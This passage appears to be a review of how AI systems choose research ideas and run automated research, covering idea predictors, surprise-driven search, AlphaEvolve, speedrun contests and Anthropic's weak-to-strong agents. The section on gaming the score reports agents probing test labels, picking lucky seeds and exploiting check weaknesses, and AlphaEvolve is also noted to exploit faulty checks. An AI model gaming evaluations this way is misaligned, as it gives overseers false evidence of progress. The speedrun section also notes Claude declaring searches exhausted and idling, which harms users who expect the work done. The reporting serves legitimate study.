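Research taste is easier to measure if we define it as accuracy in predicting, before the work is done, which ideas will work and which will matter. These are separate predictions. On the hospital ward, the first is whether falls cluster after the shift change, and the second is whether knowing this would prevent any falls. Most of the measurements concern the first kind, because an experiment can settle it in weeks, while the second may take years and can remain a matter of opinion.

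### Grading ideas on paper

The simplest way to select ideas is to have a model grade them all and pursue those with the highest grades. Researchers usually judge these grades by how closely they match experts' grades. Chen and colleagues cite findings that this match varies a lot between tasks, and that models reviewing papers focus on technical validity and give less attention to novelty than expert reviewers do. This bias is a drawback in a program meant to find new directions. However, in the comparison by Artiles and colleagues, GPT-5.5 agreed with individual experts at least as often as the experts agreed with each other. A model can therefore sometimes replace an expert grader, but this is useful only if experts can pick good ideas.

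*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) compared AI and human research ideas after researchers had carried them out. The team recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each an idea from its earlier study, in which experts had rated AI ideas as more novel than human ones. Experts had written 19 of the assigned ideas, and a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the other 24. The recruits ran the experiments and wrote short papers, and 58 reviewers graded the results without knowing where the ideas came from.

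| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before → after | AI ideas, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 → 4.9 | 5.8 → 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 → 4.5 | 5.7 → 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 → 4.8 | 6.0 → 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 → 4.0 | 5.4 → 3.4 |

The AI ideas lost their whole lead. Their scores fell more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures, and this difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence that they ended up worse than the human ideas is weaker, because the final differences are not statistically significant when each project counts once.

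Departures from the proposals explain little of the drop. The researchers could change experimental details but not the proposed method, and they made about three changes per project in both groups. Six AI ideas called for human evaluation of the outputs, and the researchers used cheaper automatic evaluation instead. Excluding those six did not change the conclusions. The drop seems to come more from how reviewers judged the ideas. When they read a proposal, they often assumed that the method would work. Once they had results, they could see when it had not, and they also noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs.

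Selection depends less on average scores than on whether the ideas rated best on paper also did best in practice. In most cases, scores on paper correlated only weakly with scores in practice. For excitement about AI ideas, the correlation was moderately negative, so a program that pursued the ideas rated most exciting would have done slightly worse than one choosing at random. Disagreement among reviewers must explain some of this weakness, since it blurs any correlation. The evidence is also limited because all the ideas were about prompting techniques and the model is now old. Still, a model trained to imitate experts' first impressions would presumably learn their mistakes too.

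### Predicting which idea will win

Wen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on results instead of opinions. Each question describes a goal and two methods from the same published paper, with the results removed. The model has to predict which method did better on most of the paper's benchmarks. After training on 6,000 earlier pairs, and given summaries of related papers, it was right on 77% of 1,585 new pairs.

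Without this training, GPT-4.1 scored about 52%, and other leading models of the time did little better. Wen and colleagues describe this as no better than random guessing, which is a little harsh because they asked about each pair twice, in both orders, and counted only consistent answers as correct. Under that rule, tossing a coin each time would score 25%.

The comparison with people used 45 pairs on language processing. Five researchers with relevant backgrounds judged each pair, and their majority vote was right on 22 (48.9%). The trained system got 29 right (64.4%). The best researcher on each topic, picked after the fact, reached 60% overall. But the system's lead over the majority vote is only seven pairs, and random guessing would get 29 or more right about 4% of the time. Wen and colleagues also tried the system on 33 comparisons from unpublished projects, some of them based on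 AI ideas, and it got 21 right (63.6%). Random guessing would do that well about 8% of the time. The result on published pairs is solid, but the evidence that the system beats experts or can judge unpublished ideas is weaker.

The system did not appear to rely much on superficial clues. It held up when the researchers added the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas. They also had a model suggest hundreds of other possible clues, and tested 289 of them. For 255 of these, accuracy stayed above 62% on pairs where the clue favored the wrong idea. Training GPT-4.1 to write out its reasoning before answering removed all the benefit of training, possibly because its own reasoning was too poor to learn from.

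Predictions that are often wrong can still be valuable when there are many ideas to choose from. Suppose that the quality of ideas follows a bell curve, and so do the predictor's scores. If the correlation between quality and score is ρ, the predictor picks the better of two random ideas with probability 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π. The best-scoring of 100 ideas will then be, on average, 2.5 × ρ standard deviations better than a typical idea:

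| Accuracy on pairs | Correlation ρ | Expected quality of the top pick from 100 | Better than about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | Average | 50% of ideas |
| 64.4% | 0.44 | +1.1 standard deviations | 86% of ideas |
| 77% | 0.75 | +1.9 standard deviations | 97% of ideas |
| 100% | 1 | +2.5 standard deviations | 99% of ideas |

Real accuracy could be lower because the training pairs come from published papers, which leave out most failures, and because an unusual idea may resemble nothing in the training data. Discoveries are also rarer than a bell curve would predict.

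Two successors from 2026 pursue the same approach. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that small fine-tuned models matched or beat frontier models at this kind of forecasting. The data came from public leaderboards for language tasks. There had been too little testing to show how much the forecasts improve a system that generates ideas.

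*Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) used predictions to choose experiments. It drew on more than 2,600 records of experiments on training and running language models, which had taken over 171,000 hours on H100 chips. Giving a model lessons from earlier experiments in the same setting raised the rank correlation between its predictions and the results of new experiments by 0.27. In a research loop limited to a fixed number of experiments, these lessons increased the best improvement found by 15.8%, while lessons from other settings increased it by 11.6%. Adding lessons could help more than switching to another model or having the model reason for longer, which suggests that taste in choosing experiments consists partly of remembering earlier results.

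All these predictors need a goal that somebody has already set. They can predict which of two methods will score higher on a benchmark, but not whether a higher score is worth having.

### Following the model's own surprise

AutoDiscovery, a program from the Allen Institute for AI, generates its own research questions. A person supplies a dataset and a budget but no research goal. Majumder and Agarwal (2025) released an early version, called *AutoDS*, in July 2025, and the institute has offered a hosted version since February 2026.

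The program looks for results that change the model's mind. Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025), in *AutoDiscovery*, describe a cycle with five steps:

1. **Propose.** The model designs an experiment on the data and writes a hypothesis about the outcome.
2. **Ask.** The program asks the model *n* times whether the hypothesis is true (30 times with GPT-4o) and counts the "true" answers, k₁.
3. **Test.** Agents write and run the statistical analysis, with up to six attempts at working code, and review the result.
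4. **Ask again.** The program shows the model the result and asks another *n* times, which gives a second count, k₂.
5. **Reward.** The program compares the two beliefs, records whether there was a surprise, and uses this to choose what to test next.

The program represents each belief as a probability distribution over θ, the chance that the data support the hypothesis. Before the test, this is Beta(1 + k₁, 1 + n − k₁). Afterwards it is Beta(1 + k₁ + k₂, 1 + 2n − k₁ − k₂), which combines both rounds of answers. The size of the shift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

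BS = D_KL(P(θ | result) ‖ P(θ)).

A shift counts as a surprise only if the average belief also crosses 0.5, so that the model switches from leaning towards "false" to leaning towards "true", or the reverse. In the original version, the search received a reward of 1 for a surprise and 0 otherwise.

Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a dataset on hurricanes and the hypothesis that storms with more feminine names cause different amounts of property damage. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the model answers "true" 6 times out of 30 before the analysis and 29 times out of 30 after it. Its average belief rises from 7/32 = 0.22 to 36/62 = 0.58, which is a surprise.

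The calculation keeps the first round of answers because the model's later answers don't take them into account. GPT-4o's average belief in the claim that health predicts lifespan was initially 0.96. After it read 25 facts in favour and 25 against, its answers averaged 0.51. Combining the two rounds gave 0.74, a more sensible response to evenly balanced evidence.

To decide what to test next, the program arranges its hypotheses in a tree, in which each new one builds on the results above it. It gives every hypothesis H the score

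s(H)/N(H) + C × √(2 ln N(parent) / N(H)),

where N(H) is the number of tests so far in the branch that starts at H, and s(H) is the number of those that produced a surprise. The first term favours branches that have been surprising, and the second favours branches with few tests. The constant C sets the balance between them. Game-playing programs use the same method, called Monte Carlo tree search, to decide which moves to examine.

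Agarwal and colleagues let the program run 500 tests on each of 21 datasets from fields such as biology, economics and behavioural science. It found 5–29% more surprises than simpler search strategies and came first on 17 of the datasets. The advantage may shrink with better models, because a search that always built on its most surprising branch did equally well when o4-mini replaced GPT-4o. A revision in February 2026 replaced the all-or-nothing reward with one that grows with the change in average belief, and let the model express degrees of confidence.

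### Surprise is a poor guide to importance

The human ratings reveal what this reward does and does not select for. Agarwal and colleagues ran the same search with four different rewards. In three of them, the model simply said whether a hypothesis was surprising, interesting or useful. People with a master's degree or doctorate in a technical field then rated more than 500 of the resulting hypotheses, three people to each:

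| What the search rewarded | Surprising to people | Interesting to people | Useful to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured shift in belief | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Model says it is surprising | 0.11 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Model says it is interesting | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Model says it is useful | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.78 |

Measuring the shift worked far better than asking the model whether it was surprised. Two-thirds of the results that shifted the model's beliefs also surprised people, and the share was still 62% among raters who knew the subject well. But raters found the hypotheses no more interesting or useful than those from the other searches. Agarwal and colleagues take this to mean that interest and usefulness are too vague to measure. The raters may also have spent too little time on each hypothesis, typically about a minute. Either way, the study gives no evidence that surprise leads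 to more valuable questions.

Surprise is probably an imperfect measure of usefulness. If patients on a ward fell more often in odd-numbered rooms, everyone would be surprised, but the finding would probably be useless. Confirming that they fall more often after the shift change would surprise few nurses but could lead to a new rota. Agarwal and colleagues chose surprise partly because earlier research had found that papers with improbable combinations of ideas tend to have more impact. But researchers had already judged those combinations worth publishing, so the finding may not hold for everything a program can extract from a spreadsheet.

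Surprise can also come from a mistake. In a check of 175 experiments on one dataset, the designs and the code were valid about 98% of the time. But a faulty analysis is more likely than a sound one to contradict a reasonable belief, so the search will tend to collect faulty ones. Most of the recorded surprises were changes from belief to disbelief, which could also happen when a dataset has too few cases to show a real effect.

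### Consulting a stored researcher

Another way to judge importance is to store a person's opinions about it and let the program look them up. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* did this for research on a simulated four-legged robot walking through a field of obstacles. The store, called kkanbu, contained 54 statements of one researcher's views on what makes research worthwhile. The researcher supplied 12 directly, and the rest came from interviews conducted by a model. One statement was that a score without an explanation of the mechanism is not a real result. Agents consulted kkanbu when they chose what to read, test and examine in the results, and which open question to take up next.

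For comparison, the same loop also ran without kkanbu, and the agents made these decisions from the general project description. In both versions, each experiment had a record stating a prediction and what would refute it, and nobody could edit that record once the experiment had started.

| | With kkanbu | Without kkanbu |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | 45 | 34 |
| Hypotheses refuted, of those completed | 20 of 27 | 19 of 27 |
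| Best newly trained controller, score out of 100 | 88.5 | 91.0 |
| Experiments on adapting the robot's behaviour after training | 5 | 0 |

Neither version settled on minor refinements, the problem kkanbu was meant to solve. The fixed records and the requirement to test explanations seem to have been enough to prevent it.

Kkanbu did change what the agents tried. Adapting a controller after training was one of four areas named in the researcher's profile, and only the version with kkanbu explored it. In one such experiment, adding a filter against collisions raised an existing controller's score by 4.9 points to 92.4, the highest in the study. The researchers chose the filter's setting from five options using the same tests that produced the final score, so the score is somewhat inflated.

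The version without kkanbu repeated itself more. Agents in seven separate strands of research had worked out that the example data never showed the robot stepping sideways by the time any of them acted on this. A shared list of findings might have prevented the repetition as well as a store of taste.

Kkanbu's hypotheses were right no more often than the other version's, and its suggestions included the failures that used the most resources. However, a different researcher operated each version, and the project description given to both already contained much of the same taste, which weakens the comparison. As it stands, the study shows that stored taste can change the direction of research without improving the scores. Stored taste also still depends on human steering, which a person provides in advance.

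### Managing a pool of ideas

Selection gets easier when results arrive during the search, because the program can correct its first guesses. Choi, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *AIM*, built a system around this. AIM starts with about ten ideas and works in rounds:

1. A model sorts all the ideas into two to five groups by approach, using any scores so far to interpret them.
2. It ranks the groups by promise, then ranks the untested ideas within each group.
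3. For each available agent, it decides whether to exploit a strong group or explore a neglected one, makes the same choice among the ideas in that group, and selects an idea to match.
4. The agents implement the ideas, and an auditor discards results that cheat or solve the wrong problem. If the code is valid but does something other than the idea described, the auditor rewrites the description so that the score belongs to what the agent really tested.
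5. The model adds new ideas by improving successes, repairing failures, combining approaches or starting afresh. It then decides how many agents to use in the next round.

Choi and colleagues tested AIM on ten programming and machine learning tasks that were scored automatically. It averaged 67.0 on five tasks about making software faster, compared with 65.4 for the best competitor, ScientistOne. On five longer tasks, it led 55.8 to 50.9. It usually used more tokens than the other systems, but on nine of the ten tasks it needed fewer than ScientistOne to reach ScientistOne's best score.

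The selection step helped most clearly on one task, speeding up a calculation called attention. The full version of AIM scored 90.5. Removing the grouping and ranking lowered the score to 85.9, a bigger drop than removing any other component caused. Grouping ideas automatically by their embeddings gave 83.4, which was worse than not grouping them at all. Having the model predict scores instead of ranks gave 89.3, but the runs varied enough that this difference may be due to chance.

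AIM's ranking of the groups had an average correlation of about 0.71 with their later results on the five software tasks. This is a less demanding test of taste than Wen's because the model had the scores of earlier ideas from the same group. Luck can also easily distort a correlation among at most five groups. AIM's ranking of single ideas could be badly wrong. In one round on a task about choosing training data, the top-ranked of six candidate ideas in a group scored 0.119, while the fifth-ranked scored 0.377 and tied the best result so far. AIM tested the fifth-ranked idea only because it reserves some effort for exploration.

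Choi and colleagues also worked out how many directions a program should try if it can't tell good ones from bad. As with repeated runs, dividing 3 by the hit rate gives the number of attempts needed for a 95% chance of success. If one direction in 20 is good, that means 60 attempts. The 25 attempts that AIM had on each software task would give about a 72% chance, so even a moderately accurate ranking of directions can save a lot of work. However, the rule assumes that one attempt reveals whether a direction is good. AIM allowed up to 12 test runs per attempt on those tasks, and with a fixed budget, every additional direction leaves fewer runs for the others. A promising idea may then look like a failure because the agent had too few runs to make it work.

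## Pursuing many lines of attack against an automatic check

A program with a fixed budget must repeatedly choose between continuing a line of attack that already works and trying a new one. Many of the clearest successes in automated research have come where an automatic check quickly scores each attempt, and the scores guide this choice. It is less clear whether these programs find new directions or only refine what they started with.

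### Deepening one line or opening another

The simplest design follows a single line of attack. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released a loop of this kind, autoresearch, in March 2026. *Autonomous Research for Open-Ended Problems* (Min, Uzunalioglu and Trabelsi, 2026) describes how the loop's agent reads the current code, changes something, runs a trial and checks the score. If the score improves, the agent saves the change. Otherwise it restores the previous version, so every experiment starts from the best version so far.

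A tree search also keeps the versions that did not win:

1. The program stores the starting code and its score as the root of a tree.
2. It picks a stored version, and an agent changes that version and runs the experiment.
3. It stores the result as a branch of the version it came from.
4. It updates the record of each branch and picks again, so it can go back to an old version when a line stalls.

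The formula that AutoDiscovery uses to pick hypotheses can also make the choice in the second step. Suppose a program has run 20 experiments, 16 on branch A and four on branch B. Half of the experiments on A were improvements, as was one of the four on B. If the constant C is 0.2, A scores 0.62 and B scores 0.49, so the program continues with A. If C is 1, A scores 1.11 and B scores 1.47, so it returns to B. The program switches from A to B when C rises above about 0.41, and the formula doesn't specify which value suits a research problem.

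Each branch requires an experiment, which may take hours of training. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning*, suggest having a model judge the candidates first and running only the promising ones. They expect existing models to judge poorly, because the goal is to find algorithms better than any in the models' training data.

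Evolutionary search, the method behind AlphaEvolve, keeps a pool of good programs and repeatedly uses a model to alter some of them. Another approach is to run agents in parallel on different parts of the problem. In *AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026), three teams worked on a small language model, one on its architecture, one on its training schedule and one on its optimizer, the rule that adjusts the model's weights during training. In one of the two tests, the agents also shared a file of directions that had already failed.

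| Search | What it keeps | How it opens a new line |
|---|---|---|
| Single loop | The best version | The agent has to think of one |
| Tree | Every version, with its score | It returns to a version with few tests |
| Evolution | A pool of good programs | It alters a different member of the pool |
| Parallel agents | Shared findings, including failures | Each agent or team takes its own direction |

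### AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) applies AlphaEvolve to 67 problems, most of which involve finding a mathematical object that is as large, small or dense as possible. AlphaEvolve's predecessor, FunSearch, evolved a single function of 10 to 20 lines and needed millions of samples from a language model. AlphaEvolve can evolve hundreds of lines of code with thousands of samples.

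When the team only wanted a good object, AlphaEvolve evolved programs that searched for one. Each program got a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object so far, and its score was the quality of what it found. One compute-heavy call to a language model could therefore produce a program that searched through millions of candidates using little compute for each. Programs that explore widely may score best early in a run, and programs that make fine adjustments may score best later, so the search can shift from exploring to refining without anyone scheduling the change.

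AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on most of the problems, beat it on several and did not reach it on others. Preparing a problem usually took no more than a few hours. One improvement concerned Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction and should be as small as possible. AlphaEvolve found a slightly smaller construction in three dimensions, and two other Google systems then proved its size and converted the proof into Lean. In four dimensions, its construction was close to one in a published paper that nobody had given it.

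Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve is good at finding the right combination of standard ideas when nobody has had time to look for it. They think it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight.

AlphaEvolve did much better when an expert on the problem wrote the advice in the prompt. It got as much as it could out of that advice but stayed within its main idea, so the expert in effect chose the direction and AlphaEvolve developed it.

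In one case, a small hint helped AlphaEvolve find a better construction. In a finite plane of q² points, a set is a Nikodym set if every point of the plane lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. The aim is to leave out as many points as possible. Without help, AlphaEvolve found sets that left out on the order of q log q points. The team then reran the experiment, adding only that it was possible to leave out about q^(3/2). AlphaEvolve immediately found sets that left out a fixed fraction of that number, and later reached the full amount. For q = 10,201, ignoring constant factors, q log q is about 94,000 and q^(3/2) is about a million.

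Like the message about seven rounds in the AES project, that hint raised the target without giving a method. A harness could imitate it on an open problem by inventing ambitious targets, but some of these would be impossible. A system that pushes towards an impossible target may well exploit faults in the check. AlphaEvolve has already exploited such faults sometimes, for instance when the check tested a condition only at sample points instead of everywhere.

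The team also learned practical lessons about the search itself:

- **Scores:** A score that changes gradually worked better in some cases. For a problem about cylinders that all touch each other, measuring the distances between them worked better than counting the contacts.
- **Related problems:** Working on several versions of a problem in one experiment improved the results considerably.
- **Parallel threads:** Twenty threads beat the published bound on a test problem much sooner than two did, but needed more model calls in total.
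- **Cheap models:** On the same problem, a cheap model needed about twice as many calls as an expensive one, yet it beat the published bound for a few dollars. It could not find the most elaborate Nikodym sets. Adding some calls to a cheap model sometimes beat using only strong ones, perhaps because the weaker model suggested different approaches.

### Karpathy's loop and the NanoGPT speedruns

Karpathy let his agent work for two days on 630 lines of code for training a small language model. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, a hit rate of about 3%. Together, the improvements made training a somewhat larger model 11% faster. *Karpathy reports 11% improvement in nanochat’s leaderboard time via autoresearch* (The Bitcoin Street Journal, 2026) mentions two of them, a missing scaling factor in the attention mechanism and missing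 regularisation on part of the model. Both look like oversights in the existing code, which a search that tries many changes is well suited to catching.

Some critics told Karpathy he had rediscovered AutoML, an older family of methods that automatically tune a model's design and settings. He replied that those methods were far weaker because his agent writes arbitrary code, learns from earlier experiments and can use the internet. An agent with these abilities could in principle try a completely different approach, and a public contest has let people check whether agents do.

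In the NanoGPT speedrun, people compete to train a small GPT model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) found that AI agents struggled even to reproduce known improvements from detailed hints. METR (2026) classified the 77 records set between May 2024 and March 2026, which cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. Four of them credit an AI agent alongside a person. METR rated these four shallow to moderate in depth, but notes that recent human records look similar. The records don't show how much people directed the agents or how many attempts failed.

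METR's figures for the whole contest suggest a fair standard for judging the agents. Ideas taken directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times faster, adapted ideas 3.0 times, and ideas invented in the contest 1.6 times. These factors multiply to roughly the total speedup, so most of the gain came from applying existing ideas, whoever applied them. But human contributors also produced Muon, an optimizer that developers of much larger models later adopted, and none of the agents' records comes close to that.

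A newer track of the contest allows changes only to the optimizer and related settings, and counts training steps instead of minutes. The AI company Prime Intellect ran two experiments on this track that gave agents much more computing power. It describes the first in *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) and the second in *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*.

| | May 2026 | August 2026 |
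|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 | 18 models |
| Scale | About 10,000 training runs in two weeks | 153 agent sessions, the longest over eight days |
| Access to other people's entries | Yes | No |
| Best agent result | 2,930 steps | 2,726 steps |
| Best human result at the time | 2,990 steps | 2,600 steps |

The agents in the May experiment beat the human record mainly by combining and tuning methods that other people had published. In a round where Prime Intellect required every idea to pass a novelty check, neither agent could improve on the baseline. A key component of Claude's record, Contra-Muon, was another contestant's work, and Claude found it only because a restart led it to look at the contest page again.

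People intervened about 100 times over the two weeks. Most interventions were only to check progress, but some stopped an agent from concentrating too much on one method or clarified the goal. Claude kept declaring the search exhausted, and once sat idle for two and a half hours until someone told it to continue. A fixed message telling it to continue would have helped. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, almost never stopped, but it could spend hours adjusting the same few settings, so it needed someone to notice when an approach had stopped producing results.

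Both agents also gave up on some ideas too early. They sometimes tested a new optimizer without first adjusting basic settings such as the learning rate. This may be why they dropped an optimizer called SOAP in the first round, though it later became part of both agents' best results.

In the August experiment, the agents had no internet access. Claude Fable 5 did best, closing 81.7% of the gap between the 3,290-step baseline and the human record. Claude Opus 5 came next with 53.6%, and GPT-5.5 closed 8.1%. According to Prime Intellect, no run produced a fundamentally new method. Nearly all the models found the same useful ideas, but the strong ones gained more from them. They repeated borderline experiments, removed components that no longer helped, and returned to failed ideas after the rest of the code had changed.

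Claude Fable 5 also tried pairs of changes that were each harmful alone but useful together. A loop that reverts every harmful change will miss such a pair unless its agent happens to try both at once. Keeping failed versions can therefore help even when the ideas are familiar.

It is unclear whether the lack of novelty is a limit of the models or of the contest, which rewards small gains and allows changes to only one part of the training process. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) tested a tree-based agent on the same track, starting it from a well-tuned optimizer so that sweeping through the settings would gain little. This makes refinement harder but doesn't rule it out, since agents can still combine known methods.

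### Anthropic's automated researcher

Anthropic's parallel agents worked on a more open problem, though one that still had a score. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, asked them how to train a strong model when only a weaker model can supply the labels. This is a small-scale version of a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The score was the "performance gap recovered":

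PGR = (student's accuracy − weak teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy with true labels − weak teacher's accuracy).

Suppose the weak teacher is right 60% of the time, and the strong model would be right 80% of the time if it trained on true labels. If the strong model trained on the weak teacher's labels instead, its PGR would be 0 at 60% accuracy and 0.5 at 70%.

The team was nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Their main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. The copies reached a PGR of 0.97 in five days and 800 agent-hours, at a cost of about $18,000. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached 0.23.

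This comparison is somewhat unfair to the researchers. They were tuning existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and had far more working hours. The agents could also submit answers to the final test as often as they liked, so they were partly optimising for that test. Even so, the gap is large, and several of the agents' methods differed substantially from one another. One, which scored 0.75, keeps only the half of the training examples whose weak labels best fit the way the strong model already groups texts. Wen and colleagues had expected many of the successful directions to fail.

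### What the agents needed at the start

In the comparison most useful for the question of steering, Wen and colleagues assigned a different research direction to each agent in one team of nine and no directions to another team of nine. The team with directions improved much faster and finished with a higher score. To see why, the researchers had Claude sort the agents' ideas into eleven families, such as combining several models or filtering the data. The agents with directions stayed spread across the families, while those without soon concentrated on a few, especially self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions.

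The directions were deliberately vague, and the agents worked out the specific ideas themselves. More detailed guidance made things worse in the team's development runs:

| What the agents received | What happened |
|---|---|
| A different vague direction each | Faster progress and a higher final score |
| No direction | The agents crowded into a few families of ideas |
| Specific ideas that Claude had written in advance | Much worse progress |
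| A fixed workflow from proposal to analysis | Worse than no workflow |

The first two rows come from the main experiment and the last two from preliminary observations, so the last two are less certain. The ideas that Claude wrote in advance clustered around a few approaches, and many that sounded sensible did not work. The fixed workflow hurt because it made agents go straight from planning to a full experiment. Without it, they first ran a small test of the assumption behind an idea.

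The researchers' contribution to the best result, a list of vague directions, was therefore small but important. They did not report a test in which a model wrote that list or agents drew their directions at random. Averroes Labs' random draw might well spread the agents out just as effectively. Wen and colleagues question whether research on such a problem needs taste or only diversity. If diversity is enough, supplying the directions should be easy to automate, at least where every direction gets a score.

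They also compared the agents with an evolutionary search that chose and altered ideas by their scores alone. Such a search can keep its ideas varied, but unlike an agent that reads the training logs, it may drop a good idea because of a trivial fault, such as too high a learning rate. In the development runs, agents did best when they could browse a local copy of everyone's findings, probably because a keyword search returns only what an agent already knows to look for.

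### Gaming the score and transferring the result

The agents found several ways to score well without solving the problem. On the maths data, they noticed that the most common answer to a question was often correct. On the coding data, they ran the programs to see which ones worked. They also tried many random seeds and kept the luckiest result. In the most direct case, an agent changed its answer to one test question, checked whether the score rose, and so learned the correct label. Wen and colleagues had predicted none of these tricks. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours.

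The earlier calculation of how many worthless results pass a check assumed a fixed false-positive rate. A search that learns from its scores can raise that rate, because it returns to any weakness in the check that has produced a high score. A check that works well on a hundred random attempts may therefore fail when each attempt builds on the last.

Tests on new data are the best protection, and here they gave mixed results. The agents' best idea also worked on the maths and coding data, while a second idea worked on maths but failed on coding. Anthropic then tried one of the top ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, and the gain of 0.5 points was too small to distinguish from noise. The researchers suspect they adapted the idea poorly, but they think the agents also tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they work with.

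### A harder test with telecom tickets

Min and colleagues gave agents a messier problem from industry. When equipment fails in a telecom network, an engineer writes a ticket, and a search system should find documents that explain or solve the same fault. Agents could change how the system represents documents, which examples it learns from, and how it trains. The main measure was how often the first document returned was a correct one:

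| System | First result correct |
|---|---|
| Standard keyword search | 7.2% |
| Human-designed single model | 20.0% |
| Human-designed combination of models | 25.1% |
| Best system the agents found | 34.3% |
| Company's best human-designed system | 38.0% |

The agents' best system needed only 17 experiments and about $150–200 in model fees. The project took ten weeks, while people had spent about ten months on the earlier systems. However, the agents started from data, code and tests that people had prepared.

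Almost all of the agents' improvements were adjustments, such as lengthening the text the model could read or changing how often it saw certain kinds of examples. The company's best system uses another model to re-rank the results and write extra training data. In some runs, the instructions described techniques of this kind, but no agent tried any of them.

The starting language model seems to have mattered more than Min and colleagues acknowledge. They conclude that teams of agents did about as well as single agents, but each of the three teams scored below all five single agents. The best team result was 26.5%, after 132 experiments. The teams started with a different language model from the single agents, and agents of both kinds rarely proposed replacing the model they were given, so a poor starting model could account for much of the difference.

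This is weak evidence about the limits of AI in general. The study covers one task and eight runs, some with very few experiments, and the agents were not the strongest available. One of them, Claude Sonnet 5, closed only 26.8% of the gap in the August speedrun, about a third as much as Claude Fable 5. But stronger models in that speedrun also relied on familiar methods, so the preference for adjustments is probably not limited to weaker models.

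### Training agents to discover

If agents tend to tune what they start with, developers could try to train them to discover algorithms instead. This training needs many practice problems, because an agent that practises on only a few will learn tricks specific to them. Goldie and colleagues built DiscoGen, which generates practice problems automatically, and DiscoBench, a fixed set of problems for testing.

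A problem in DiscoGen asks an agent to write one or more parts of a machine learning system, such as the optimizer or the network design. The agent develops its algorithm on some datasets, and the program then tests it on others that the agent never saw. For a field with m replaceable parts, d datasets and b versions of the software, the number of possible problems is

6 × b × (2^m − 1) × (3^d − 2^(d+1) + 1).

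Each problem combines one of three goals, one of two kinds of starting code, and a choice of at least one part to write. Each dataset is also used for development, for testing or not at all, with at least one for development and one for testing. Across 14 fields, these choices give about 99 billion possible problems. That total exaggerates the variety, because one field accounts for 98% of it and the median field has about 60,000.

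On DiscoBench, three open models produced working code in 55–71% of attempts when they had to write one part and in 18–41% when they had to write every part. Overall, none matched the standard human-designed algorithms.

Goldie and colleagues then used DiscoGen to improve an agent's prompt. A second model rewrote the prompt 30 times, using the results on between 1 and 30 different problems. The table gives Elo ratings, which come from pairwise comparisons as in chess, for the hidden test data:

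| Problems used to improve the prompt | Rating in fields used for practice | Rating in new fields |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 965 | 983 |
| 5 | 978 | 994 |
| 10 | 991 | 1000 |
| 30 | 1067 | 1024 |

In the fields used for practice, the rise from 965 to 1067 means the last prompt would win about 64% of comparisons with the first. The rise in new fields is smaller and could be due to chance. Prompts developed on many problems contained more general advice about research than prompts developed on a few, which focused on details of those problems. This is encouraging for searches over prompts, although people still chose the fields, the replaceable parts and the goals. Goldie and colleagues have not yet used DiscoGen to train a model's weights, which might have a larger effect.

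They also tested whether the starting code restricts an agent. An agent given a working algorithm to improve produced valid code in 92.4% of attempts, compared with 75.4% when it started from an empty file. Its ratings were also higher (1101 against 899). But in the results Goldie and colleagues examined, algorithms that began from working code often stayed close to it. A developer who judges the agent only by its score would always give it working code, and would probably see fewer new ideas.

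## Mathematical results of 2026 and how much people steered them

Mathematics has the strictest automatic check of any field, and in 2026 AI systems passed it on problems that people had failed to solve for decades. Lean has verified many of the proofs, so much of the debate is now about who deserves credit, which depends largely on how much people steered the systems.

### A bound that nobody asked for

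The closest case to an unsteered search concerns the Riemann zeta function, which equals zero at infinitely many points. According to the Riemann hypothesis, all the zeros that matter for the distribution of prime numbers lie on one vertical line. Mathematicians had not proved this, but they had shown that at least 41.6% of these zeros lie on the line. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how an unreleased version of Claude raised the figure to 67.2%.

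Jarred Sumner, the staff member who made the request, had asked for the hypothesis itself. Claude tried 650 ideas and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and Claude spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, each an instance of Claude with its own task. Of the 45 that worked on ideas, two developed the key ones, 13 passed ideas to those two, and 30 tried to develop new ideas without success. Another 13 subagents checked the arguments, and the last two helped write the paper.

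In 1973 Montgomery introduced techniques for studying how the zeros are spaced, but they relied on assuming the hypothesis. Four mathematicians had recently removed that assumption, and Claude combined their results with a 2000 paper by Bombieri. No person had pointed it to either source. Claude set up a space of functions in which zeros on the line correspond to positive directions and zeros off the line to negative ones. It then applied an inequality that needs only first and second moments, roughly an average and a measure of spread. According to Anthropic, the bold step was to treat the positive and negative directions together.

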